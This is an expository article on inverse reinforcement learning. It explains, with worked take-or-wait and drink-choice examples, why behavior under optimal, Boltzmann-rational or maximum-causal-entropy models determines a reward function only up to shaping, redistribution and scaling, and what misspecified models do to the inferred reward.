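# Partial identifiability of reward functions and robustness to wrong models of behavior

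## How a reward function is inferred from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) wants from what it does. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to every step it can take. A policy represents its behavior as a rule for choosing actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

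*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats together two problems that remain even when an observer has unlimited data. The first, partial identifiability, is that different reward functions can produce exactly the same behavior, so the data can only narrow the reward to a set of candidates. The second, misspecification, is that the observer has to assume some link between reward and behavior, and the assumed link is never quite right for real people.

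In practice, people infer reward functions because they are hard to write down. Chess is an easy case (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but there is no obvious formula for how well a robot is cleaning a table. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application of reward inference. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters that describes how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

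Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behavior in a 1998 paper. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he suggested it as a way to model human and animal behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit the same paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms and characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and used heuristics to pick one reward from it.

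Economists had worked on a version of this question for much longer. Revealed preference theory starts from what a consumer buys at given prices and asks what preferences could explain the purchases. Its best-known result is Afriat's theorem, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies to IRL. The theorem gives an exact test of whether any utility function could explain a finite record of purchases and, if one could, a method for constructing a family of them. It cannot identify a single one, because any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same purchases. *Preference Elicitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) made the connection explicit by stating IRL as a problem of eliciting preferences. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in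 inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) explains that IRL extends the problem from single decisions to long sequences of them, where an action may matter mainly for what it makes possible later.

### States, actions and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The transition function τ gives the probability of each possible next state s'. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent receives a reward R(s, a, s') for each transition. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state.

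For example, an agent in state S might have two actions. It can "take" a reward of 10 and stop, or "wait", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state M, where it receives 12 and stops. Every outcome is deterministic. Stopping means entering a terminal state, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines as a state that leads only back to itself and gives no reward.

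The return of a sequence of moves is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, taking has a return of 10 and waiting has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. With γ = 0.8, waiting has a return of 9.6, so taking is better. The two returns are equal at γ = 10/12, or about 0.83.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its expected return, J(π), is the average of G over everything random in the agent's choices and in the environment. It is often useful to break that overall score down by state and action. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onward for an agent that follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that does a in s and follows π from then on. The advantage A^π(s, a) is the gap between them. In symbols, with E for the average over next states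 s':

Q^π(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ V^π(s') ]

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent at S flips a fair coin to choose between taking and waiting. The action values are 10 for taking and 10.8 for waiting, so the value of S is 10.4, and the advantages are −0.4 and +0.4.

V⋆, Q⋆ and A⋆ denote the same quantities for an agent that acts as well as possible. Here V⋆(S) = 10.8, the optimal advantage of waiting is 0, and that of taking is −0.8. An optimal advantage is never positive. It is zero for a best action, and for any other action its size is how much value an otherwise optimal agent loses by taking that action once.

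### Three models of behavior

To infer a reward function from a policy, the observer needs a behavior model, which is an assumed function from reward functions to policies. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavior models.

In the oldest and simplest model of behavior, the agent is optimal, which means it takes only actions with A⋆(s, a) = 0. In the example, it always waits when γ = 0.9 and always takes the 10 when γ = 0.8. When the two actions are equally good, any mixture of them is optimal, so the model does not always predict a single policy. The model also doesn't allow for mistakes, so if the agent with γ = 0.9 takes the 10 even once, an observer who assumes optimality has to reject the true reward.

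People do slip, which is why many algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational policy instead:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the agent picks the better one. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the agent waits with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), about 0.69. Raising β to 5 increases that probability to 0.98, and lowering β to 0.1 brings it close to 0.5. Only the differences between action values matter, so the agent is less likely to choose an action the further its value falls below the best one.

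The third model is the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The agent maximizes expected return plus a bonus for randomness at every step:

J_MCE(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

H is the Shannon entropy, −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero when one action is certain and log 2 (about 0.69) when two actions are equally likely. The weight α sets how much this entropy counts. The entropy is called "causal" because at each step it depends only on what the agent knows by then. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy of whole trajectories would also include the randomness of the environment, so an agent that maximized it would favor actions with random outcomes.

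The policy that maximizes this objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" action value in place of Q⋆:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s', b) / α) ]

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials acts as a softened maximum. It is never below the value of the best option at s', and it is larger when several options are nearly as good.

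The difference from Boltzmann rationality lies in that term. A Boltzmann agent randomizes now but ranks its actions as if it would act perfectly ever after. As Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, put the distinction, only the maximum entropy objective makes an agent seek out states where it will be able to randomize later. In the take-or-wait example the two models coincide for α = 1 and β = 1, since M leaves nothing to choose. But let M offer two equally good ways of collecting the 12. The Boltzmann agent still waits with probability 0.69, because the best it can get at M is still 12. For the MCE agent, M is now worth 12 + log 2, about 12.69. Waiting is then worth about 11.42, and the probability of waiting rises to 0.81. (This counts no bonus after the agent has stopped.)

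Skalse and Abate interpret the entropy bonus in terms of bounded rationality, which avoids the seemingly odd assumption that people like randomness for its own sake. For example, a traveler may have to choose between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. A perfect planner might take the route with changes, while someone who knows that plans go wrong prefers the direct train because errors matter less there. The entropy bonus roughly captures this preference.

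Economists interpret this behavior differently. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the best action, but each action carries a random payoff that only the agent can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that if these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell-shaped curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the resulting policy is exactly the MCE policy with α = 1. The reward is the same under both interpretations, but records of states and actions cannot show whether an odd choice was noise or a response to a payoff hidden from the observer.

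### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose an observer has watched the agent at S long enough to be certain that it waits with probability 0.69. The observer also knows that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that waiting itself gives no reward. Which rewards are consistent with what the observer knows?

The frequency determines only the gap between the two action values, which is 0.8. Rewards of 10 for taking and 12 at M produce that gap, but so do rewards of 1 and 2 (0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8) or 100 and 112. The reward at M is twice the reward for taking in the second pair but only 12 percent larger in the third. More observations can't distinguish the three reward functions, because all three lead to the same policy and therefore the same data. Changing one of them into another is an example of potential shaping, a family of reward changes that never alters which policies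 are optimal.

An observer who is wrong about the agent can infer the wrong reward. Suppose the agent is optimal with γ = 0.8, so it takes the reward of 10. An observer who knows about the 10 but assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the reward at M is at most 11.1, since otherwise waiting would have been better. The true reward at M is 12, so the observer has ruled out the correct answer. Assuming the wrong noise model also causes errors. If an observer sees the MCE agent above wait with probability 0.81 and takes it for a Boltzmann agent, they infer a reward of about 12.69 at M, because they count the bonus for randomness as part of that reward.

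Outside toy examples, the observer's model of the agent can be wrong in any respect. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, describe somebody who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person has full knowledge infers that they wanted a walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model leaves out something that shaped the choice, the learned reward can reflect the person's beliefs or constraints as well as their preferences. Better models help, but Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to expect one free of all error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They ask whether a mostly accurate behavior model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

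### Copying an agent and learning what it wants

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Sometimes it is used only to copy skilled behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Similarly, a machine that has learned rewards of 1 and 2 instead of 10 and 12 still waits at the right rate, which is good enough for copying behavior.

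The other purpose of inferring a reward function is to find out what someone wants, so the reward function is itself the result. Steinhardt and Evans show that a theory can predict behavior well and still be wrong about what the person wants. In their example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behavior on 99 percent of the days but gets the motive backwards.

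Knowing people's true preferences also matters for predicting how they would act, or fare, under conditions nobody has observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so past data offer little basis for estimating the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how economists inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute behavior under other rates. The economists found that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a tax on financial trades as a similar case, where knowing only how investors behave today is not enough.

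Advocates of IRL often cite this ability to carry over to new conditions as its advantage over plain imitation, but the ambiguity can cause errors when conditions change. Suppose the agent at S gets a third option, which is to receive a sure 5 and then stop. This option is worse than both existing ones if their rewards are 10 and 12, but better than both if their rewards are 1 and 2. Both reward functions fitted the agent's earlier behavior perfectly.

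## Reward changes that leave behavior unchanged

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. The added rewards should not change which policy is best, but sometimes they do. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

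Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a row of states that ends at a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step toward the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent can then gain 1 each time it steps forward and back, so without discounting it gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

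### Potential shaping

The remedy is to charge the agent for a step back exactly what it earned for the step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in a general form. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

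In Klassen's row, the states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now incurs an extra penalty of 3, so a round trip loses 2, as it did with no bonus.

To see why this never changes which policy is best, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γ Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ [γ Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ² [γ Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

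The term γ Φ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with −γ Φ(s₁) in the second, γ² Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with −γ² Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore falls by exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

Because the shift applies to every trajectory, it also applies to averages over trajectories. For any policy π, V^π(s) and Q^π(s, a) both fall by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage A^π(s, a), stays the same. J(π) falls by the average potential of the starting states.

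In the take-or-wait example, let Φ(M) = c and let Φ be zero everywhere else. The reward for waiting changes from 0 to 0.9c, and the reward at M changes from 12 to 12 − c. The return from waiting is 0.9c + 0.9 × (12 − c) = 10.8 for every c, and the return from taking is still 10. With c = 12, the agent receives 10.8 for waiting and nothing at M, as if it enjoyed the wait. With c = −10, it loses 9 by waiting and then receives 22 at M, as if it were making a sacrifice for a large prize. The agent's choices fit both of these very different accounts of what it wants.

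Shaping also explains why the rewards of 1 and 2 fitted the same behavior as 10 and 12. If Φ(S) = 9 and Φ(M) = 10, the reward for taking now becomes 10 − 9 = 1, the reward for collecting becomes 12 − 10 = 2, and the reward for waiting stays at 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Both returns from S drop by 9, so the gap between them is still 0.8.

Klassen points out a special case in which the potential of each state equals its optimal value, here 10.8 for S and 12 for M. Every state then has an optimal value of zero under the new reward. In the example, taking has a reward of −0.8, while waiting and collecting both have a reward of 0. The new reward function no longer includes the prize at M, only a small penalty for taking.

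If a task ends after T steps, the cancellation leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which does not shrink to zero and may depend on what the agent did. The usual safeguard is to give every terminal state a potential of zero, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

A penalty of 1 per step can change the agent's preference. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is potential shaping with Φ = 10 in every state, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If the penalty continued forever after the agent stopped, both of its returns would fall by 10 and its preference would not change. But if the penalty ends when the agent stops, taking is worth 9 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9, so the agent now prefers to take.

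Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change of this kind that is safe in every environment. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may make a bad policy look optimal. Observers in IRL usually assume that they know the transition function τ, and for a given τ, more changes to the reward leave behavior unchanged.

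### Moving reward between possible outcomes

Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B. Another gives −96 for A and 100 for B. The average is 2 in both cases, so an agent that maximizes expected return treats the action the same way under either reward function.

This is an example of successor redistribution, which covers any change that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state:

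E[ R₂(s, a, s') ] = E[ R₁(s, a, s') ]

Successor redistribution leaves the action values Q^π(s, a) unchanged because they depend on the reward only through this average over next states. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards give a policy the same action values exactly when they differ by successor redistribution. In this respect it changes less than potential shaping, which shifts all the action values at a given state by the same amount.

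The two reward functions could still describe people with opposite wishes, one hoping for A and the other dreading it. Their behavior doesn't reveal the difference, because they can choose whether to gamble but not the outcome. The argument assumes that only the average return matters. Somebody who refuses any gamble in which they could lose 96 is not maximizing expected return in these units. The argument also assumes even odds. At any other odds, the two reward functions give the gamble different expected returns.

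If a transition has probability zero, its reward has no weight in the average and can take any value. In a deterministic environment, such as the take-or-wait example, changing such rewards is the only kind of redistribution possible. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, no redistribution is possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch made that assumption, and Ng and Russell assumed in 2000 that the reward depends only on the state, so neither analysis includes this form of ambiguity.

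### Positive scaling

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every expected return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative c would reverse the ranking, and c = 0 would make all policies tie.

An optimal agent behaves the same way after such a change, but a noisy agent doesn't. Doubling the rewards in the take-or-wait example to 20 and 24 increases the gap between the two action values from 0.8 to 1.6. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 then waits with probability 0.83, up from 0.69. If the rewards are ten times their original size, it almost never takes.

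In the Boltzmann formula, β and Q⋆ appear only as a product, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. An observer who knows β can work out the scale of the rewards from how often the agent chooses a worse action. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell whether the agent has large rewards and chooses carelessly or has smaller rewards and chooses more carefully.

### Rewards that rank every policy the same way

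The policy ordering of a reward function is the ranking of all policies by expected return. For a given transition function and discount factor, two reward functions have the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. This theorem first appeared in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

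One direction follows from how each change affects expected returns. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, redistribution leaves it unchanged, and scaling multiplies it by a positive number. Together they give J₂(π) = a J₁(π) + b with a > 0, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For the other direction, Skalse and Abate describe each policy by its occupancy measure. This is a list that gives, for each transition, how often the agent can expect to make it, with a transition at step t counted as γ^t. In the take-or-wait example, a policy that waits with probability p has an occupancy of 1 − p for taking, p for waiting and 0.9p for collecting. To get the expected return, multiply each entry by its reward and add up:

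J(π) = 10 × (1 − p) + 0 × p + 12 × 0.9p

Expected return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, so its contours are parallel and evenly spaced. If two such functions rank all policies the same way, they must share their contours and increase in the same direction. They can differ only in how steeply they increase and by an added constant, so again J₂ = a J₁ + b.

Skalse and Abate count dimensions to find all the rewards that give exactly the same J. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function is a table of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. The occupancy measures of all policies span 31 dimensions (10 × 3, plus 1), so knowing J for every policy fixes 31 independent linear combinations of those numbers and leaves 369 dimensions free.

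Redistribution accounts for 360 of these, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has 10 possible next states and only one average to preserve, which leaves 9 dimensions per pair. Shaping has one dimension per state, or 10 in total, but keeping J exactly the same requires the average potential of the starting states to be zero, which removes one. Redistribution and shaping therefore account for all 360 + 9 = 369 dimensions, so there are no other kinds of change that preserve J. Scaling accounts for the factor a, and the tenth dimension of shaping accounts for the constant b.

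Most of the 370 free dimensions in this table of 400 numbers come from letting the reward depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and the action has 40 entries here. Shaping removes 10 dimensions, leaving 30, one of which is the overall scale.

Economics has a similar result. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, a utility function represents them, and this function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant (a positive affine transformation). The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree.

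Skalse and colleagues apply this to sequences of actions by treating the return of a trajectory as its utility. They show that positive affine changes of the return correspond to positive scaling of the reward together with potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. Rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach can also change freely. Preferences between arbitrary lotteries over trajectories therefore determine the reward more precisely than the ordering of policies does. For example, one could ask a person whether they would rather land in A or in B, and the answer would distinguish the reward of 4 and 0 from the reward of −96 and 100. One could also ask which starting state they would prefer. A ranking of policies doesn't reveal either preference, because a policy determines neither where the agent starts nor whether it lands in A or B.

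### Rewards that share only their best policies

Often the observer sees only what the agent considers best, which leaves much more room. An optimality-preserving transformation is any change to the reward that keeps exactly the same set of optimal actions in every state. Skalse and colleagues characterize these changes with a function ψ (psi), which assigns a new value to each state. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is some ψ for which

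E[ R₂(s, a, s') + γ ψ(s') ] ≤ ψ(s)

holds for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁.

To construct new rewards using the inequality, one first chooses a value for each state. One then sets the rewards so that every action that was optimal yields exactly that value and every other action falls short of it by any amount.

In the take-or-wait example with γ = 0.9, setting ψ(S) = 5, ψ(M) = 100 and ψ = 0 at the terminal state means that collecting at M must give a reward of 100. Waiting was optimal, so its reward plus 0.9 × 100 must equal 5, which makes the reward −85. Taking was not optimal, so its reward can be anything below 5, such as 4.9 or −1,000,000. An optimality-preserving transformation only has to keep the gap between the values of waiting and taking above zero. Potential shaping could have produced the same two state values, but it would have fixed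 the reward for taking at 4.2, because it preserves the original gap of 0.8. Scaling would have multiplied the gap by the same factor as every reward.

Two reward functions share all their optimal policies exactly when they differ by a transformation of this kind. The proof is short. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the condition on ψ amounts to

ψ(s) = max_a E[ R₂(s, a, s') + γ ψ(s') ]

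This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function V₂⋆. So ψ is V₂⋆, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal actions under R₂. By construction, they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, then ψ = V₂⋆ satisfies the condition.

The word "all" matters in this theorem. Every policy is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere, so that function shares at least one optimal policy with any other reward function. It shares all of its optimal policies only with reward functions that also make every policy optimal.

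This wider class is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, which concerns reward changes that are safe even if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Potential shaping is safe in this sense, but using the wider class requires knowing which actions are optimal, or at least having a good estimate.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used such estimates in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose rewards are so rare that learners need a bonus for exploring. They tested three existing methods for adding a bonus without changing the optimal policies, two of them based on potentials, and none did better than the plain exploration bonus, which lacks that guarantee. Their own method adjusts the bonus only where it would change which actions are best, and it outperformed the plain bonus. They also proved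 that every non-trivial environment allows some optimality-preserving bonuses that have no potential-based form. The guarantee for their method assumes exact values, but in the game the agent had only its own running estimates.

The extra freedom is a problem for an observer who wants to know what somebody prefers, as a single choice between three drinks shows. The table lists three possible reward functions and, for each, the expected reward of flipping a coin between tea and water.

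| Reward function | Tea | Coffee | Water | Coin flip, tea or water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Third | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

An optimal agent chooses tea every time under all three reward functions, so they differ only by optimality-preserving transformations. Coffee and water rank differently under the first and second. The first and third rank the drinks in the same order, but their policy orderings differ. Coffee is better than the coin flip under the first (9 against 5) and worse under the third (1 against 5). A policy ordering includes policies that randomize, so it depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as on which option comes first.

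If a machine could always find the best policy and the environment stayed the same, it would serve tea under either reward. But Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often miss the global optimum in practice, so they suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. For example, if the first reward is the true one and the machine has inferred the second, it might fail to find tea and pick the next best drink under the inferred reward. It would then serve water, which is worth 0 to the person, instead of coffee, which is worth 9.

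## What optimal and noisy behavior reveal about the reward

An observer who sees somebody order tea every time can't tell whether that person also likes coffee. The observer can learn more from someone whose choices are noisier. For example, an optimal agent always orders tea, whether its rewards for tea, coffee and water are (10, 9, 0), (10, 0, 9) or (10, 1, 0). A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 orders coffee 27 percent of the time under the first reward function, water 27 percent of the time under the second, and tea on all but about 2 occasions in 10,000 under the third.

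### Grouping rewards by the behavior they produce

Skalse and colleagues describe such differences with an invariance partition. Let f be any function that takes a reward function and computes something from it, such as a policy. The invariance partition of f sorts all reward functions into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group if and only if f(R₁) = f(R₂). If f is a behavior model, an observer with unlimited data can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is. The three drink rewards are in the same group under the optimal model but in three different groups under the Boltzmann model.

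Uses of a reward have partitions too. Suppose the observer wants the reward in order to compute g(R), for instance an optimal policy. Inferring the wrong reward does no harm as long as g returns the same thing for it as for the true one. Data from f are therefore good enough for computing g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions, so that each group of f lies inside a single group of g. Skalse and colleagues then call f "no more ambiguous than" g. The Boltzmann-rational policy is no more ambiguous than the set of optimal policies, because its most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones. The reverse is false, as the drinks show.

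If g can be computed from the output of f, then two rewards that give the same f also give the same g, and no algorithm can tell them apart from the output of f alone. For example, any two rewards that differ by successor redistribution have the same action values, including the soft action values of an MCE agent. All three behavior models compute the policy from action values, so each gives the same policy whether the rewards for two equally likely outcomes are 4 and 0 or −96 and 100.

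### From choice frequencies to rewards

Suppose the observer knows the complete policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent, along with β, γ and the transition function. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels from the difference between two log-probabilities:

Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b) = (1/β) [ log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) ]

In the take-or-wait example, the agent waits with probability 0.69 and takes with probability 0.31. With β = 1, the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is 0.8, which is the gap between the two action values.

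Let b be the most likely action in state s. This action is optimal, so Q⋆(s, b) equals V⋆(s), and the left side becomes the optimal advantage A⋆(s, a). The observer can compute every optimal advantage this way. The policy contains no further information, because the optimal advantages determine it.

Getting from advantages to rewards requires one more equation. The action value is V⋆(s) + A⋆(s, a), and it is also the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

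E[ R(s, a, s') ] = A⋆(s, a) + V⋆(s) − γ E[ V⋆(s') ]

The observer knows everything on the right except V⋆, and any guess for V⋆ gives a reward consistent with the observations. We can choose an arbitrary number V(s) for each state and use the formula to define the expected rewards. The largest advantage in a state is always zero, so the best action there achieves a total of V(s). This means V satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for the new reward, so it is the optimal value function of that reward. The new reward therefore gives the observed advantages and policy.

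In the take-or-wait example, if S has value v and M has value m, the formula gives a reward of v − 0.8 for taking, v − 0.9m for waiting and m for collecting. Setting v = 10.8 and m = 12 gives the original rewards of 10, 0 and 12, and setting v = 1.8 and m = 2 gives 1, 0 and 2.

Lowering V by some function Φ of the state adds γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the expected reward, which is potential shaping. The formula constrains only the expected reward of each action, so it also allows successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to exactly these two changes. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier research on this ambiguity had covered optimal and MCE policies but not Boltzmann-rational ones.

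The result for MCE policies is the same, and the formula is even simpler:

E[ R(s, a, s') ] = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s') ]

Here V is the soft value, α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b) / α). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. For any policy that takes every action with positive probability, and any function V of the state, exactly one such reward produces an agent with that policy and soft value V. We can check that V is the soft value by substituting the formula into the definition. The sum of exponentials becomes exp(V(s)/α) times the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1, so the definition returns V(s). Kang shows that the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so no other value function is possible. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving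 the result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models.

Setting V to zero everywhere leaves a reward of α log π(a | s). An agent with this reward has no reason to plan ahead, since every state is worth the same. The MCE agent with α = 1 waits with probability 0.81 because M offers two equally good ways of collecting 12. Its behavior also fits a reward equal to the log-probability of each action, which is −1.64 for taking, −0.22 for waiting and −0.69 for either way of collecting. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. They say the ambiguity arises because an action's value combines an immediate reward with a preference about where to be next, and one policy doesn't show how much comes from each.

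Every policy that gives each action a positive probability is the MCE policy of some reward, and the same argument works for the Boltzmann model. So if the reward can be any function of state and action, an observer who has chosen the wrong one of these models can still fit the behavior of one agent in one environment perfectly. The observer can't detect the mistake from that behavior, and it causes an error in the inferred reward.

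### How many numbers the policy supplies

Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A reward function that may depend on the next state is a table of |S| × |A| × |S| numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy has |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, and the observer learns |S|(|A| − 1) numbers in total.

In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, that is 30 out of 400, and redistribution and shaping account for the rest. In Cao and colleagues' setting, where redistribution is impossible, only the values of the 10 states remain undetermined.

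The noisy policy leaves most entries in the reward table undetermined, but it is enough to rank all policies, because neither redistribution nor shaping changes their order.

### Why mistakes are informative

An observer watching an optimal agent learns which of two actions is better. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer also learns how much better. Suppose waiting is better than taking by 0.08, 0.8 or 8. An optimal agent always waits in all three cases, while a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 waits 52, 69 or 99.97 percent of the time, respectively.

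An observer can thus learn more about the reward from a less competent agent, but only because the model assumes that the agent makes an error less often when it would lose more reward. If the agent instead erred on a fixed 10 percent of its choices, regardless of the stakes, the observer could infer its best action from the frequencies but not the size of the gap. An observer who does not know β can infer only the relative sizes of the gaps.

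Large gaps are also hard to measure in practice. At β = 1, a gap of 8 produces one error in about 3,000 choices, and a gap of 20 produces one in about 500 million. From any realistic record of choices, an observer can learn only that the gap is large, which is not much more than they would learn from an optimal agent. Skalse and colleagues similarly caution that their results on noisy comparisons between trajectories rely heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data.

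### Inequalities from optimal behavior

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first described what optimal behavior reveals about the reward. Their reward depends only on the current state, so it is a list R with one number per state. They relabel the actions so that the observed policy takes a₁ in every state. For each action a, P_a is the table of transition probabilities for an agent that always takes a.

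The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, starts from the definition of optimality. The current state's reward is the same whatever the agent does, so a₁ is optimal if it leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those reached by any other action:

P_a₁ V ≥ P_a V

The value of the observed policy satisfies V = R + γ P_a₁ V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequality produces Ng and Russell's condition:

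(P_a₁ − P_a) (I − γ P_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

The left side is a list with one entry per state, and every entry must be at least zero. That makes |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities. A noisy policy gives the same number of constraints, but they are equations. In the take-or-wait example, let x be the reward for taking, w for waiting and m for collecting. These rewards belong to actions, but the reasoning is the same. If an optimal agent waits, the observer learns that w + 0.9m ≥ x. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 waits with probability 0.69, the observer learns that w + 0.9m = x + 0.8.

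A reward of zero in every state always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, because both sides are then zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly. Ng and Russell avoided the zero reward by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives, which a linear program can find.

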